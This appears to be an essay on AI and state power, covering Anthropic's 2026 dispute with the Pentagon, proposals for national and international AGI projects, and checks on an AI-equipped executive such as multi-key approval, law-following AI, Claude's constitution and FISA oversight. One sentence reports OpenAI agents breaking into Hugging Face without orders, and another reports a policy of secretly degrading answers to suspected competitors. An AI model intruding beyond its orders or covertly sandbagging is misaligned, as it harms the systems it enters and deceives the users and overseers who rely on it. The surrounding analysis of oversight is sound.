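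### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 Anthropic tested whether a company could limit what a state does with its AI. American defence and intelligence agencies had used its Claude models since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for military users had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, according to the undisputed facts in *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026).

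In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. The company agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two, on autonomous killing and surveillance. Its CEO, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, and Anthropic believed that AI made new kinds of surveillance possible that existing law did not address.

On 24 February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, which would cut it off from military work. He warned that he might instead invoke the Defense Production Act to make the company supply Claude without the restrictions. As Judge Rita Lin later pointed out, using the Act would have meant that Anthropic was essential to national security, not a threat to it.

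Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company, including work unrelated to the military.

The Pentagon issued its label under two laws, and Anthropic had to challenge it in two separate courts. In California, Lin ruled for the company on 27 August. She found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. The Pentagon had feared that Anthropic could secretly interfere with Claude, but by then neither side disputed that the company had no access to models running on national security systems. Lin also noted that the Pentagon had kept negotiating a contract with Anthropic after declaring it a risk.

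In Washington, the D.C. Circuit appeals court had refused in April to suspend the label issued under the other law. The court saw only "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" if the label stayed, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon's 'supply chain risk' designation*. On 25 September it upheld the label by two votes to one. The majority accepted that Anthropic might have noble intentions but held that its motives were irrelevant. The Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority found it reasonable for the Pentagon to have feared that Anthropic would design Claude to refuse work the department considered authorised.

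The two courts' findings contradict each other less than they appear to, because a company that cannot alter a model already in use can still train the next version to behave differently. After the September ruling, the Pentagon could remove Claude from its systems and stop contractors from using it in Pentagon work, but the ruling did not bar Anthropic from the rest of the government. Neither dispute was necessarily over, since Anthropic said it was considering further review and Axios had expected the government to appeal against Lin's decision (*Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026).

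### What the disputes show

Anthropic's refusal did little to restrain the military directly. Its restrictions were only contract terms, and it could not see how the Pentagon used Claude or enforce the terms technically. In late March, a month after Trump's order, the military was still using Claude in its bombing campaign in Iran, according to a Washington Post report quoted in The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight*.

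Hegseth also told Anthropic that the Pentagon had many other suppliers that had never raised such concerns. A state that can choose between suppliers is blocked only if all of them refuse. Suppose each company would refuse a request with probability 0.5, independently of the others. A single supplier would block the state half the time, but five would all refuse only 0.5⁵, or about 3%, of the time. So competition stops any one company from dictating to the state, but it also makes a company's refusal easier to get around.

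The refusal was more useful as a warning. The public learned from it which limits the Pentagon would not accept in a contract, and Congress got a chance to write them into law.

Hegseth's position also has a democratic argument in its favor. Nobody elected Amodei, and a company that can veto lawful military uses could one day block something that most voters want. This argument is strongest when the law already addresses the question, and weaker for surveillance, because part of Anthropic's case was that the law had fallen behind.

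The export-control suspension of Anthropic's models in June shows how quickly a state can check a company. Anthropic needed six months to win its final ruling from Judge Lin, although she had granted temporary relief within a month. A government can therefore act before the company has a chance to contest the decision. That speed is valuable if a model is dangerous, but officials could use the same power against a company that had annoyed them.

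Lin's ruling makes such abuse harder to disguise because she examined what officials said and did at the time instead of simply accepting their claim to be protecting national security. But the D.C. Circuit's decision shows that an official may still win under a law that applies even if the company had no bad motives.

### One national project

A government that did not trust companies with advanced AI could merge their frontier work into one project. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to develop AGI. Earlier that year, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted in *Situational Awareness* that the government would take over the work, partly because start-ups could not protect such powerful systems from foreign spies.

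Supporters of a single project can also point out that it would have no domestic rivals to race against, and that the government could stop it with one order. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) concludes that centralisation would probably still do more harm than good because it would concentrate power, but stresses that this conclusion is very uncertain.

Its analysis of the race with China depends on the size of the American lead. Suppose American companies would develop AGI in 36 months and China would do so in 42. The United States could pause for six months to work on safety and still be first. If it put all its AI chips into one project, it might finish in 30 months and have a 12-month lead. But if China responded with its own national project and finished in 34 months, the American lead would shrink to four months. Bureaucracy might also slow the American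 project down. Even with a long lead, a government that had created the project to beat China could have political difficulty pausing it.

The security argument for a single national project is better. Suppose that each of five companies has a 5% chance of losing its weights to thieves in a given year, independently of the others. The chance of at least one theft is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. A single project would therefore be safer overall even if spies tried so much harder to break into it that its chance of theft was 15%. But thieves who broke into the weakest company might get an inferior model, whereas the national project would hold the best one. The government could also help companies protect their weights without taking them over.

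Each extra project also adds a chance that somebody will accidentally build a dangerous system. But if there were only one project and it chose a bad approach to safety, no competitor would be trying a better one.

Forethought identifies three ways a single project would concentrate power. It would have no rivals with the expertise and motive to expose its misconduct. It would also have less reason to sell its best systems, so the rest of the country would have weaker AI. Finally, it would work more closely with the government, leaving fewer independent centres of power.

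Good design could reduce these problems. For example, the project could do only the initial training and safety tests, and then share models almost as good as its best with private companies, which would adapt and sell them. But the project's leaders could abandon this policy, whereas competing companies have to sell good products to survive. Forethought's researchers had seen no convincing plan to stop a very powerful project from ignoring the limits on it. The leaders of such a project might already be able to mount one of the AI-enabled coups described earlier.

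Forethought also thinks that governments could probably regulate a race between Western companies, but this looks less likely after 2026, when Congress passed no comprehensive law and Anthropic weakened its promise to pause. There is somewhat more support for Forethought's hope that companies would compete to be safer, since OpenAI promised to admit outside evaluators after Anthropic had done so.

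The government could also take control of AI companies without merging them. If Hegseth had used the Defense Production Act, private investors would still have owned Anthropic, but the Pentagon would have set the terms on which the company supplied Claude. Forethought's objections to a single project would partly apply to several companies that all had to obey the same official.

Some measures fall between a free market and a single project. Developers could be required to get a public body's approval before trying to train a significantly more capable model. Forethought's researchers also suggest requiring the leading developer to sell its rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective computing power of its best one. This would keep rivals within about a factor of ten of the leader in effective computing power, while leaving the leader an advantage worth competing for.

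### Spreading AI widely

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, wants to prevent any government, company or popular movement from becoming too powerful. In his essay *Balance of Power* (2025), he worries that a group with twice its rival's resources may make more than twice as much progress. If the ratio of their resources then grows by 1% a year, the group will have four times as much as its rival after about 70 years.

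Historically, organisations became clumsier as they grew, and they lost their secrets because employees changed jobs and rivals copied their products. Buterin thinks modern technology weakens both limits. Automation lets a large organisation coordinate its work with fewer people, and a company can now sell access to a product without letting customers examine or change it.

Buterin therefore wants governments to make knowledge spread. His examples include the European rule that phones must use a standard charging port and bans on contracts that stop employees from joining competitors. He also suggests taxing products more heavily if their makers keep the technology secret.

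In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, the computer scientist Andy Konwinski accepts that AI could help people carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons, but objects to letting a few companies decide who may do research on the most capable systems. His example is a policy that allowed Anthropic to secretly make its AI give worse answers to people who seemed to be using it to train competing systems. Anthropic reversed the policy after researchers complained. Konwinski thinks the company's mistake was to assume it had the right to set such a policy.

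He proposes a research commons, in which scientists from many institutions would share computing power, advanced models and funding from governments, charities and companies. The commons would have less money than the largest companies, but he hopes this would push researchers towards methods those companies had overlooked. He also expects that having more independent researchers would reveal more safety problems, as open criticism has helped to do in aviation and medicine.

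A research commons is much less risky than publishing a model's weights, since it could check who its members are and withdraw their access. A company can also correct a flaw in a model that runs on its own computers. Once a developer has published the weights, nobody can recall the copies, and users can remove the safeguards.

Suppose a company offers a model to 10,000 vetted researchers and then publishes it, so that 100 million people use it. If people who want to cause mass harm were equally common in both groups, 10,000 times as many of them would now have access to the model. To keep the danger the same, defences would have to stop 9,999 of every 10,000 attacks that would previously have succeeded. Vetting should keep out some dangerous people, so the increase could be even larger.

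Buterin proposes developing defensive technology faster, including more secure software and better protection from disease. He also expects societies that can defend themselves easily to be freer. In *Vitalik Buterin on defensive acceleration*, an interview with 80,000 Hours, he suggests that island powers are more likely to value freedom and trade, whereas people on the Mongolian steppe had to conquer or be conquered. The pattern has large exceptions, such as Japan, an island country whose rulers kept most foreigners out for over two centuries.

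Better defences would be worth having no matter who controls the most capable AI, but they may take longer to build than a dangerous model takes to spread. Developers can fix a flaw in a common program in days, while a new vaccine takes months to test and manufacture.

Publishing weights may also do less to spread power than Buterin hopes. A student with a downloaded model can run one copy slowly, while a large company can run a million copies of the same model in its data centres. Free models would therefore leave much of the power with whoever owned the chips, the most concentrated part of the industry.

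### Treaties and shared projects

Countries could keep their own AI industries but sign a treaty that limits how powerful their systems can be. The treaty's value would depend on inspections. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 had no inspection system, and the Soviet Union secretly ran a huge biological weapons programme after signing it. The 1987 treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union on shorter- and intermediate-range missiles let each side's inspectors watch the other destroy its missiles.

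Inspectors could count AI chips, but the count would have to be very accurate. Suppose a country has 10 million chips and inspectors can account for them to within 2%. The country could hide 200,000, twice as many as xAI's Colossus data centre had when it opened in 2024. Inspectors would also need to know what the declared chips were doing without learning commercial or military secrets. A treaty would leave the domestic checks on each government in place, so it would concentrate power less than a shared project would.

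Intelsat is an example of a shared project. A group of mostly Western countries founded it in 1964 to run communications satellites, and it helped to broadcast the first Moon landing five years later. Each member's voting power depended on how much it had invested, and the American member, a private company called Comsat, began with 61%. Important decisions needed at least 12.5 percentage points more than the largest member's share, which initially meant 73.5% of the votes. The United States could block any such decision, since the other members together had only 39%, but it needed some of their votes to pass one. A permanent agreement later limited any member to 40% of the votes on the governing board.

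A similar AI project could give several governments a veto while leaving the United States enough influence to want to join. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* includes a draft treaty, and its author tentatively considers such a project feasible and desirable. That assessment is more optimistic than Forethought's view of a single Western project. But *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), also from Forethought, describes most of the research as work in progress that the organisation does not plan to continue.

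The comparison with Intelsat has two serious weaknesses. The Soviet Union stayed out and set up a rival organisation in 1971. That did not make Western satellites dangerous, but an AI project without China would not stop the most important race. Intelsat's largest shareholder also could not use the satellites to overpower the others, as it might with advanced AI. If the project's data centres were in the United States, American troops could seize them regardless of the voting rules. Members could put essential equipment in several countries, but each site would need protection from spies.

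### A world authority

A world authority could do more than a treaty or a shared project, because it could stop a country that refused to cooperate. The United States proposed a similar authority for nuclear technology in 1946. Under the Baruch Plan, an international body would have controlled the most dangerous nuclear activities, and no country could have used its veto to escape punishment. The Soviet Union rejected the plan, partly because it expected the body to favour the United States.

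The economist Bryan Caplan gave the main argument against a world state in *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008). Citizens have seldom overthrown totalitarian governments. Nazi Germany lost a war, and leaders in China and the Soviet Union gradually lost faith in their system, partly because richer and freer countries showed that another system worked better. A world state would have no rivals to defeat it, offer refuge to its critics or show its people a better system. Caplan guessed that a world totalitarian government had a 5% chance of emerging within a thousand years and lasting for at least another thousand.

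That figure is a personal estimate, and outside rivals do not always bring down a tyranny. North Korea has survived for decades beside a much richer South Korea. But Caplan's argument requires only that rivals make a dictatorship more likely to end. If they do, removing all of them at once is a serious and possibly irreversible loss.

A world authority over AI could be much narrower than a world state. It might license the largest training runs and have no police, taxes or army. Such an authority would be less dangerous, but it could not force the United States or China to obey. If it were powerful enough to overcome both, Caplan's objection would apply in full.

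### Talks between the United States and China

The two governments are still far from any of these arrangements. On 25 September 2026, after Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, the White House announced a dialogue on AI risks and benefits and a channel for reporting AI incidents. The official texts, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), do not even use the same name for the dialogue. It is the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" in the American text, which uses Trump's preferred term for AI, and the "AI Dialogue" in the Chinese text.

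On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the United States and China to share methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping them under human control, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A treaty would require the two countries to agree on what counts as dangerous, and shared testing methods would make that easier.

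Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions made by AI, and that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions". Joe Biden and Xi had agreed two years earlier that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The new understanding is broader but vaguer, because governments may disagree about which actions are major.

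Chinese state media described Xi's position in more general terms. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) says he called for closer cooperation to guard against the risks of AI and keep it under human control. It also criticises the American rules on remote access to advanced chips, issued three days before the meeting.

At a press conference the next day, Trump said the two countries could create safeguards together, but he also said "Whoever wins SI wins", according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026). He planned to keep restricting chip exports. Rivals can cooperate on safety while competing, as Washington and Moscow did during the Cold War, but neither Washington nor Beijing is likely to slow down if it expects the winner to gain everything.

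The incident channel could still stop one country from mistaking an accident for an attack. In July, for example, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without orders. If similar agents had broken into a Chinese ministry, Beijing might have assumed that Washington was responsible. A warning could help prevent retaliation, but only if the American government knew about the break-in and China believed its explanation.

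## Which checks could hold an AI-equipped state to account?

A government can misuse AI whether it owns the systems or rents them from companies. Inspectors and internal rules work well against a corrupt official or a careless department, but much less well against a president or prime minister who can dismiss the inspectors and rewrite the rules. Forethought accepts that a powerful leader could remove many of the protections it recommends. It still expects them to help, because a leader can't remove some of them without other people's cooperation, and because a leader who never sees a clear chance to seize power may never try.

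Most safeguards also slow a government down, though by very different amounts:

| Safeguard | Who operates it | What it stops | Cost in speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AI for legislatures, courts and auditors** | Each institution's own staff | An executive that knows far more than those who check it | Almost none |
| **Approval by several parties** | Officials from different branches | One person ordering a grave action | Minutes to days |
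| **Independent suppliers** | Purchasing departments, under rules set by the legislature | One flaw or hidden loyalty affecting the whole government | Months at the start, little afterwards |
| **Audits and public logs** | Inspectors, auditors and courts | Misuse that officials try to hide | Little, unless the audit comes before use |
| **Powers that lapse** | The legislature | Temporary powers becoming permanent | None at first, then a debate at each renewal |
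| **Law-following AI** | Developers and outside testers | Machines carrying out illegal orders | Delays when the law is unclear |

### Giving other institutions their own AI

Suppose a ministry uses AI to produce 10,000 pages of evidence for a new policy, and the committee that must approve the policy has six staff. They can read only a small part and have to trust the ministry about the rest. With its own AI system, the committee could check the figures against earlier reports and look for claims that the evidence does not support. A court could use similar tools to find patterns across thousands of cases, such as a tax office pursuing only the president's critics.

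The executive could defeat this by withholding the data, without tampering with the AI. Legislators and auditors therefore need a legal right to copy records directly from government systems, instead of asking a ministry to select them. Even then, a legislative majority loyal to the president may not want to use that right. Germany's constitution requires parliament to set up a committee of inquiry if a quarter of its members ask for one, and a similar rule could give an opposition access to government data.

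Legislatures sometimes weaken themselves. The US Congress used to have an Office of Technology Assessment, which gave lawmakers technical advice that did not come from the executive or from companies. Congress stopped funding it in 1995, saving just over $20 million a year.

### Several keys for grave actions

Some uses of AI are so dangerous that no one person should be able to order them alone. Examples include sending armed robots against people inside the country and retraining the systems police use. A government could set up its AI systems to carry out such orders only after several officials have each entered a cryptographic key.

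American nuclear forces have a two-person rule, which prevents a single officer from launching a weapon. But the president can order a launch without anyone else's agreement, so the rule does not protect the country from a rogue president. To guard against this, a similar rule for AI would need keyholders whom the president did not appoint, such as a judge and the leader of the opposition.

Suppose each keyholder would approve an abusive order with probability 0.2, and would fail to approve a legitimate one with probability 0.1, perhaps because nobody could reach them. If they act independently, the choice of rule makes a large difference:

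| Approvals needed | Chance that an abusive order goes ahead | Chance that a legitimate order fails |
|---|---|---|
| **One of one** | 20% | 10% |
| **Two of three** | 10% | 3% |
| **Three of three** | 0.8% | 27% |
| **Four of five** | 0.7% | 8% |

Requiring approval from four of five keyholders is slightly safer than requiring it from three of three, and it blocks far fewer legitimate orders because an order can go ahead with one keyholder missing. But if the president picks five people who always vote together, the chance of abuse rises back to 20%.

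Collecting four keys might take an hour, which is too long to stop an incoming missile. Any workable rule would therefore have to exempt urgent defence, and a president might then describe a crackdown as urgent defence. He could also order engineers to rebuild the system without the keys. Rebuilding it would take time and the help of people who understood what they were doing, so others would have a chance to find out.

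### Dividing suppliers and armed forces

Buying AI from several independent suppliers reduces the risk that every government system has the same hidden loyalty. Forethought recommends this for military AI, and also recommends preventing any one person from directing enough of it to stage a coup. But the executive usually does the buying, which weakens this check. A legislature could refuse to fund a critical system with only one supplier, but a president could claim that an emergency left no time to find another.

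Dividing a state's armed forces can help protect its ruler from a coup. James Quinlivan's *Coup-Proofing* (1999) describes how the rulers of Iraq, Syria and Saudi Arabia gave important posts to relatives and members of trusted communities, built a second armed force alongside the regular army, and set up several security agencies that watched the army and each other. The second force could be weaker than the whole army as long as it was loyal and close enough to fight whichever units a plotter could bring to the capital.

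Erica De Bruin tested this approach in *How to Prevent Coups d'État* (2020), using data on security forces in 110 countries over fifty years. Coup attempts were less likely to succeed when rulers had presidential guards, militarised police or militias to counterbalance the army. This fits Singh's account of coups as coordination games, since officers cannot all join the winning side if an armed rival has its own reasons to resist. But these forces caused resentment in the army that could provoke new attempts, and an attempt that met armed resistance could turn into a civil war.

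Dividing an army can make it worse at fighting foreign enemies. In *The Dictator's Army* (2015), Caitlin Talmadge argued that Saddam Hussein's efforts to prevent coups had damaged Iraq's army in its war with Iran, and that units fought much better after he relaxed the restrictions late in the war. Automated forces might avoid some of this damage, because machines do not resent a rival unit. But systems that cannot give each other orders would still be harder to coordinate in battle. Two automated forces could also misidentify each other's movements as an attack and start fighting before anyone had time to stop them.

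A more basic limitation of coup-proofing is that rulers use it to protect themselves. A divided army restrains a president only if part of it answers to someone else. In the United States, state governors normally command their own National Guard troops, but the president can take control of them. Dwight Eisenhower did so in Arkansas in 1957, after the governor used the Guard to keep Black pupils out of a school in defiance of a court. A president planning a coup could use the same power to take away a governor's means of resisting.

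### AI that refuses illegal orders

A government could require AI systems themselves to obey the law, instead of dividing control over them. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes designing AI agents to obey the law even when their operators tell them to break it. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) explains that this proposal builds on the ordinary law of agency. Employees keep their own duty to obey the law, so an employer cannot escape responsibility by ordering someone else to commit a crime. *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that a government should verify that AI agents will refuse illegal instructions before giving them any of its power.

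An AI agent cannot refuse illegal orders until someone decides which laws it must follow. Following every law would be very difficult, and in the earlier series *Law Following AI 1 Sequence Introduction and Structure*, O'Keefe asked only for compliance with a defined set of human rules. For a government system, the obvious core is constitutional rights, criminal law and the rules on who may use force.

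Even perfect obedience to those laws would leave gaps. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) points out that an action can be harmless when a person does it and damaging when an AI system does it faster or on a much larger scale. Concepts such as criminal intent are also hard to apply to a machine. American agencies, for example, can legally buy personal data from brokers without a warrant, according to Mother Jones' *Privacy advocates push Dems to do something about warrantless surveillance* (2026). A law-following system might therefore agree to combine purchased location data on everyone who attended a protest.

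Disputes over what the law means are harder to resolve. If the AI follows the government's lawyers, the executive can decide for itself what is legal. In 2002, Justice Department lawyers wrote secret opinions that approved waterboarding and other brutal interrogation methods. The department later withdrew those opinions. In February 2025, President Trump ordered executive branch employees not to adopt legal positions that contradicted his or the attorney general's. A safer AI would follow court rulings first and rely on executive opinions only when the possible harm was small.

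Let p be the probability that an order is illegal, H the harm from obeying an illegal order and C the harm from refusing a lawful one. Refusing is better when pH is greater than (1 − p)C, or

p > C/(C + H).

For a routine tax letter, wrongly obeying and wrongly refusing might do equal harm, so the AI should refuse only if the order is more likely than not to be illegal. If wrongly obeying an order to arrest opposition leaders would do 19 times as much harm as wrongly refusing it, the AI should refuse whenever the chance that the order is illegal is above 5%. A judge could then decide whether the order is legal, which would take hours or days.

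A leader who controls the legislature can avoid refusals by changing the law. In March 1933, the German parliament passed the Enabling Act, which let Hitler's government make laws without parliamentary approval. The vote reached the required two-thirds majority, but the government had arrested or driven out the Communist members. An AI system that checked only the published result would have treated the act as valid.

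Developers could instead train the system to follow the law as it stood on a fixed date. That would block some abuses, but it would also block reforms that voters wanted and give unelected developers lasting influence. A better compromise would be for the constitution to delay particular changes, such as closing a court or removing the AI's duty to refuse, until after the next election. The delay would help only if that election were free.

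Law-following AI protects much better against a leader who has to break the law than against one who can rewrite it. Either leader could also replace the AI with a more obedient system, unless the law required outside testers to approve the replacement.

### Claude's constitution

In January 2026, Anthropic published a constitution for Claude that describes how the company wants its models to behave. It asks Claude to refuse to help anyone concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks, and compares Claude to the soldiers and officials whose cooperation a takeover has traditionally needed. It also forbids Claude from ever helping with the most extreme and illegitimate seizures of control, whatever the argument for doing so.

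To judge whether power is legitimate, Claude is supposed to consider how someone is gaining it, whether courts, elections and the press can still check it, and whether the person is acting openly. Winning an election is a fair method, while fraud and evading constitutional limits are not. Under Claude's constitution, its support for checks and balances need not depend on the law requiring them. Claude could therefore refuse to help cancel an election even if the legislature had made the cancellation legal, whereas a system that only followed the law might help.

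The disadvantage is that legitimacy is much vaguer than legality. Supporters of democracy may disagree about whether a government is abusing its power by adding judges to a court or redrawing electoral districts. No institution can settle what is legitimate the way a court can settle what the law says. Claude's judgment would also depend on training that Anthropic controls.

Anthropic's constitution covers the general Claude models it offers to the public, and the company says some specialised models do not fully fit it. Anthropic can also revise the constitution or train a model differently. Its promise to restrain itself would therefore be more convincing if outside auditors could test every model, including those that only the company or a government uses.

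Nobody elected Anthropic, which is a democratic objection both to its limits on military use and to Claude's refusals. But under Anthropic's constitution, Claude should object openly and not sabotage the work, so the government can still use its own staff or another supplier. Elections also give governments authority for a limited period, so a model that refuses to help cancel the next election protects voters' power.

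The objection is much stronger when the case is less clear or the government depends heavily on one company. If Claude handled most of a country's welfare claims, Anthropic's views about a disputed reform could matter more than the legislature's. The same would be true if every large developer trained its models to refuse the same policies.

Legislatures should write the main rules for government AI, and courts should interpret them. A company's own rules are easiest to defend as a narrow backstop for extreme cases, such as a leader who has shut down the legislature. But these rules are easy to get around, as the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic showed.

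### How a secret court oversees surveillance

The United States has used a court to oversee secret surveillance for almost fifty years. In the 1970s, congressional investigators found that intelligence agencies had spied on civil rights leaders and opponents of the Vietnam War. Congress responded with the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA), which created a court that considers surveillance applications in secret and normally hears only the government's side. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026), officials who want to monitor someone must swear to facts showing probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent.

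The court's approval figures look alarming, but they cover only final applications, which the government files after it has had a chance to hear the court's concerns about a draft. *Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act Court Orders 1979-2022*, a table from the privacy group EPIC, lists about 33,700 applications from 1979 to 2012 and only 12 rejections, some of them partial.

The court's record for 2025 looks very different depending on whether one counts final or proposed applications. The Department of Justice (2026) reported that the court approved all 250 final applications for electronic surveillance and changed eight of them. The courts' administrators counted 257 proposed applications, including a few for physical searches alone. The court changed 82 of these, refused 15 in part and refused three completely, or 39% in total.

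Neither figure shows whether the court asked the right questions. EPIC's table also records that the court modified 200 of 212 applications for business records in 2012, which looks strict. In the same period, the judges tightened many details of the surveillance but still let the National Security Agency (NSA) collect records of most Americans' phone calls in bulk.

Americans learned about this in June 2013, when the NSA contractor Edward Snowden gave secret documents to journalists. Members of the congressional intelligence committees already knew, but secrecy rules stopped them from telling voters. Three months earlier, Senator Ron Wyden had asked the director of national intelligence, James Clapper, whether the NSA collected data on millions of Americans. Clapper said it did not, at least not wittingly. Wyden knew this was wrong but could not say so publicly. Clapper later apologised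 for the answer.

In 2015, a federal appeals court ruled that the law had never authorised bulk collection of phone records. Congress ended the practice the same year with the USA FREEDOM Act, which also let the surveillance court appoint outside advisers. The *Director's Report on Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Courts' Activities* now publicly lists the number of applications the courts change or refuse.

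A court and two committees had overseen the programme for years, but it ended only after one person broke the rules and told the public. An agency that replaced most of its analysts with AI would have fewer people who might do that. Secret oversight therefore needs a way to inform the public without relying on a leak, such as a duty to publish important legal rulings within a fixed time.

### Searches that nobody logged

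The reforms did not stop abuse elsewhere in the system. Section 702 of FISA, which Congress added in 2008, let agencies collect the messages of foreigners abroad through American companies. The surveillance court approved the programme's rules once a year, without considering each target. There were an estimated 349,823 targets in 2025, up from 291,824 the year before, according to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026). Spending ten minutes on each target would take about 58,000 hours a year, or the full-time work of 29 judges. The court has 11 judges, and most also do other work.

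When a foreign target writes to an American, the agencies can keep the American's messages too. The FBI can then search the collection for an American by name without a warrant. In *The Writ Rides the Defense Bill*, Locke Step describes a 2022 court opinion that reported more than 278,000 improper searches, including some for protesters and for 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign.

A 2024 law tightened the rules for searches and added penalties for breaking them, but it also let the government demand help from a much wider range of companies. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) cites FBI figures showing that searches for Americans fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 7,413 in 2025. Goitein (2026) told Congress that the real number might be much higher because the FBI had not tracked all of its searches.

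Homeland Security Newswire's *Why Is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?* discusses an unpublished 2026 court ruling that, according to press reports, criticised agencies for using filters to find Americans' messages without recording this as a search. FBI director Kash Patel had said more than 99% of the bureau's searches followed the rules, but a compliance rate cannot include searches nobody logged.

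Suppose an agency makes 100 abusive searches and auditors check a random 5% of its log. If all 100 are in the log, the auditors have a 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4%, chance of finding at least one. If the agency omits 90, the chance falls to 40%. If it omits all 100, the chance is zero.

Cryptography can help auditors detect changes to an agency's search logs. Each day, the agency could publish a short code calculated from that day's log. If someone later altered the log, it would no longer match the code, and an auditor would notice. The public could see the code without learning any secrets. But an auditor could not use the code to detect a search that was never logged, so the software should be unable to run a search until it has recorded it.

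Locke Step makes a related argument for requiring warrants. Judges approved all of the FBI's applications to monitor Carter Page, a former Trump campaign adviser, and investigators later found 17 significant errors and omissions in them. But the FBI had to set out its reasons in sworn documents, which gave investigators much more to check than a search log would have.

An executive can also disable audits by removing the auditors. In January 2025, President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general, who investigate misconduct inside federal agencies. A judge later ruled that the dismissals broke the law but did not reinstate the inspectors. Trump also removed three members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which reviews surveillance programmes, that January, leaving it with too few members to function fully.

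### What happens when a power expires

Congress gave Section 702 an expiry date to force itself to reconsider the programme. In June 2026, the House rejected a three-week extension by 218 votes to 198. Locke Step reports that Democrats objected to Trump's choice of a housing regulator, Bill Pulte, as acting intelligence director, while 19 Republicans voted against the bill because it did not require warrants. The law expired on 12 June.

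The surveillance continued. As the Congressional Research Service explains, existing court orders and instructions to companies remain valid until they expire, and the court had reportedly approved another year of surveillance in March. They are due to run out on 17 March 2027. Jay Clayton, now director of national intelligence, testified that the lapse had not substantially reduced collection, according to Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?*

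In late 2026, intelligence officials wanted Congress to renew the surveillance law before Democrats took control in January. Jim Himes, the leading Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, also wanted a quick renewal and warned Republicans that the next Congress would pass a very different version. As of 18 November, negotiators had not decided whether to add the renewal to the annual defence bill. Privacy groups opposed adding it because legislators would then have to accept the surveillance or vote against the whole bill. In a letter quoted in Common Dreams' *As Key Democrats Betray Party and US Public, Coalition Says Don't Renew*, the groups also argued that AI had made it cheaper for the government to analyse Americans' data.

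The expiry date gave Congress leverage, because officials had to ask for votes they would not otherwise have needed. But it has not stopped the surveillance so far, and two senior Republican senators suggested the administration could draft an executive order to fill the gap if necessary. A president who claimed to have the authority already could try to continue without Congress.

Expiry dates are much weaker if the executive can renew its own powers. Under the National Emergencies Act of 1976, a US emergency ends after a year unless the president extends it. Presidents have extended the emergency over Iran every year since 1979. Congress can pass a resolution to end an emergency, but the president can veto it. Overriding the veto takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber, so a president can keep an emergency going with the support of only 34 of the 100 senators. If emergencies lapsed unless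 Congress renewed them, the president would need a majority in both chambers.

Emergency powers should let a government use an AI system immediately, but that authority should end after perhaps 30 days without a vote. The system should also stop accepting emergency orders on that date, because a legal deadline has no effect if officials keep giving orders and the system keeps carrying them out.

### Is AI a fourth branch of power?

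*The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) proposes treating some advanced AI systems as a fourth actor in society, alongside people, the state and businesses. It traces how these four gain and lose economic, epistemic, narrative, authoritative and physical power. Epistemic power concerns what people know, and narrative power concerns the stories they use to make sense of it. The paper recommends a federal system in which the four check each other.

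Existing laws miss some of the ways AI can weaken accountability. Data protection law might cover an agency's mishandling of one person's records, and product safety law might cover a defect in a particular system, but neither addresses a legislature's dependence on the agency's AI for most of its information. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues cite research showing that AI rules concentrate on systems already in use, after developers have made the most important design choices. Governments therefore have good reason to put terms on logs, keys and refusals into contracts before they buy AI systems.

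Treating AI as a fourth actor works less well when the executive is the threat. Unlike Madison's branches, an AI system that does whatever the president wants has neither the means nor the motive to resist him, so it makes the presidency stronger. Counting it as a separate actor could make the government look more balanced than it is. This approach fits better when nobody fully controls the system, or when officials depend on its advice so heavily that it shapes their decisions.

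Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues say their proposals rely on liberal-democratic institutions that can distribute power. Their framework is therefore more useful to a democracy deciding where to put checks than to one whose leader has started removing them.

### Which checks would survive a hostile executive?

The ranking below is based on whose help an executive would need to defeat each check, assuming the legislature has written each check into law.

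| Rank | Check | How the executive could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| **1** | Keys held by people the executive does not appoint | Win over or threaten the keyholders, or get engineers to rebuild the system |
| **2** | Law-following AI that outsiders have tested | Change the law, or replace the system without new tests |
| **3** | Powers that lapse unless the legislature renews them | Win a majority, or find people and machines willing to continue without one |
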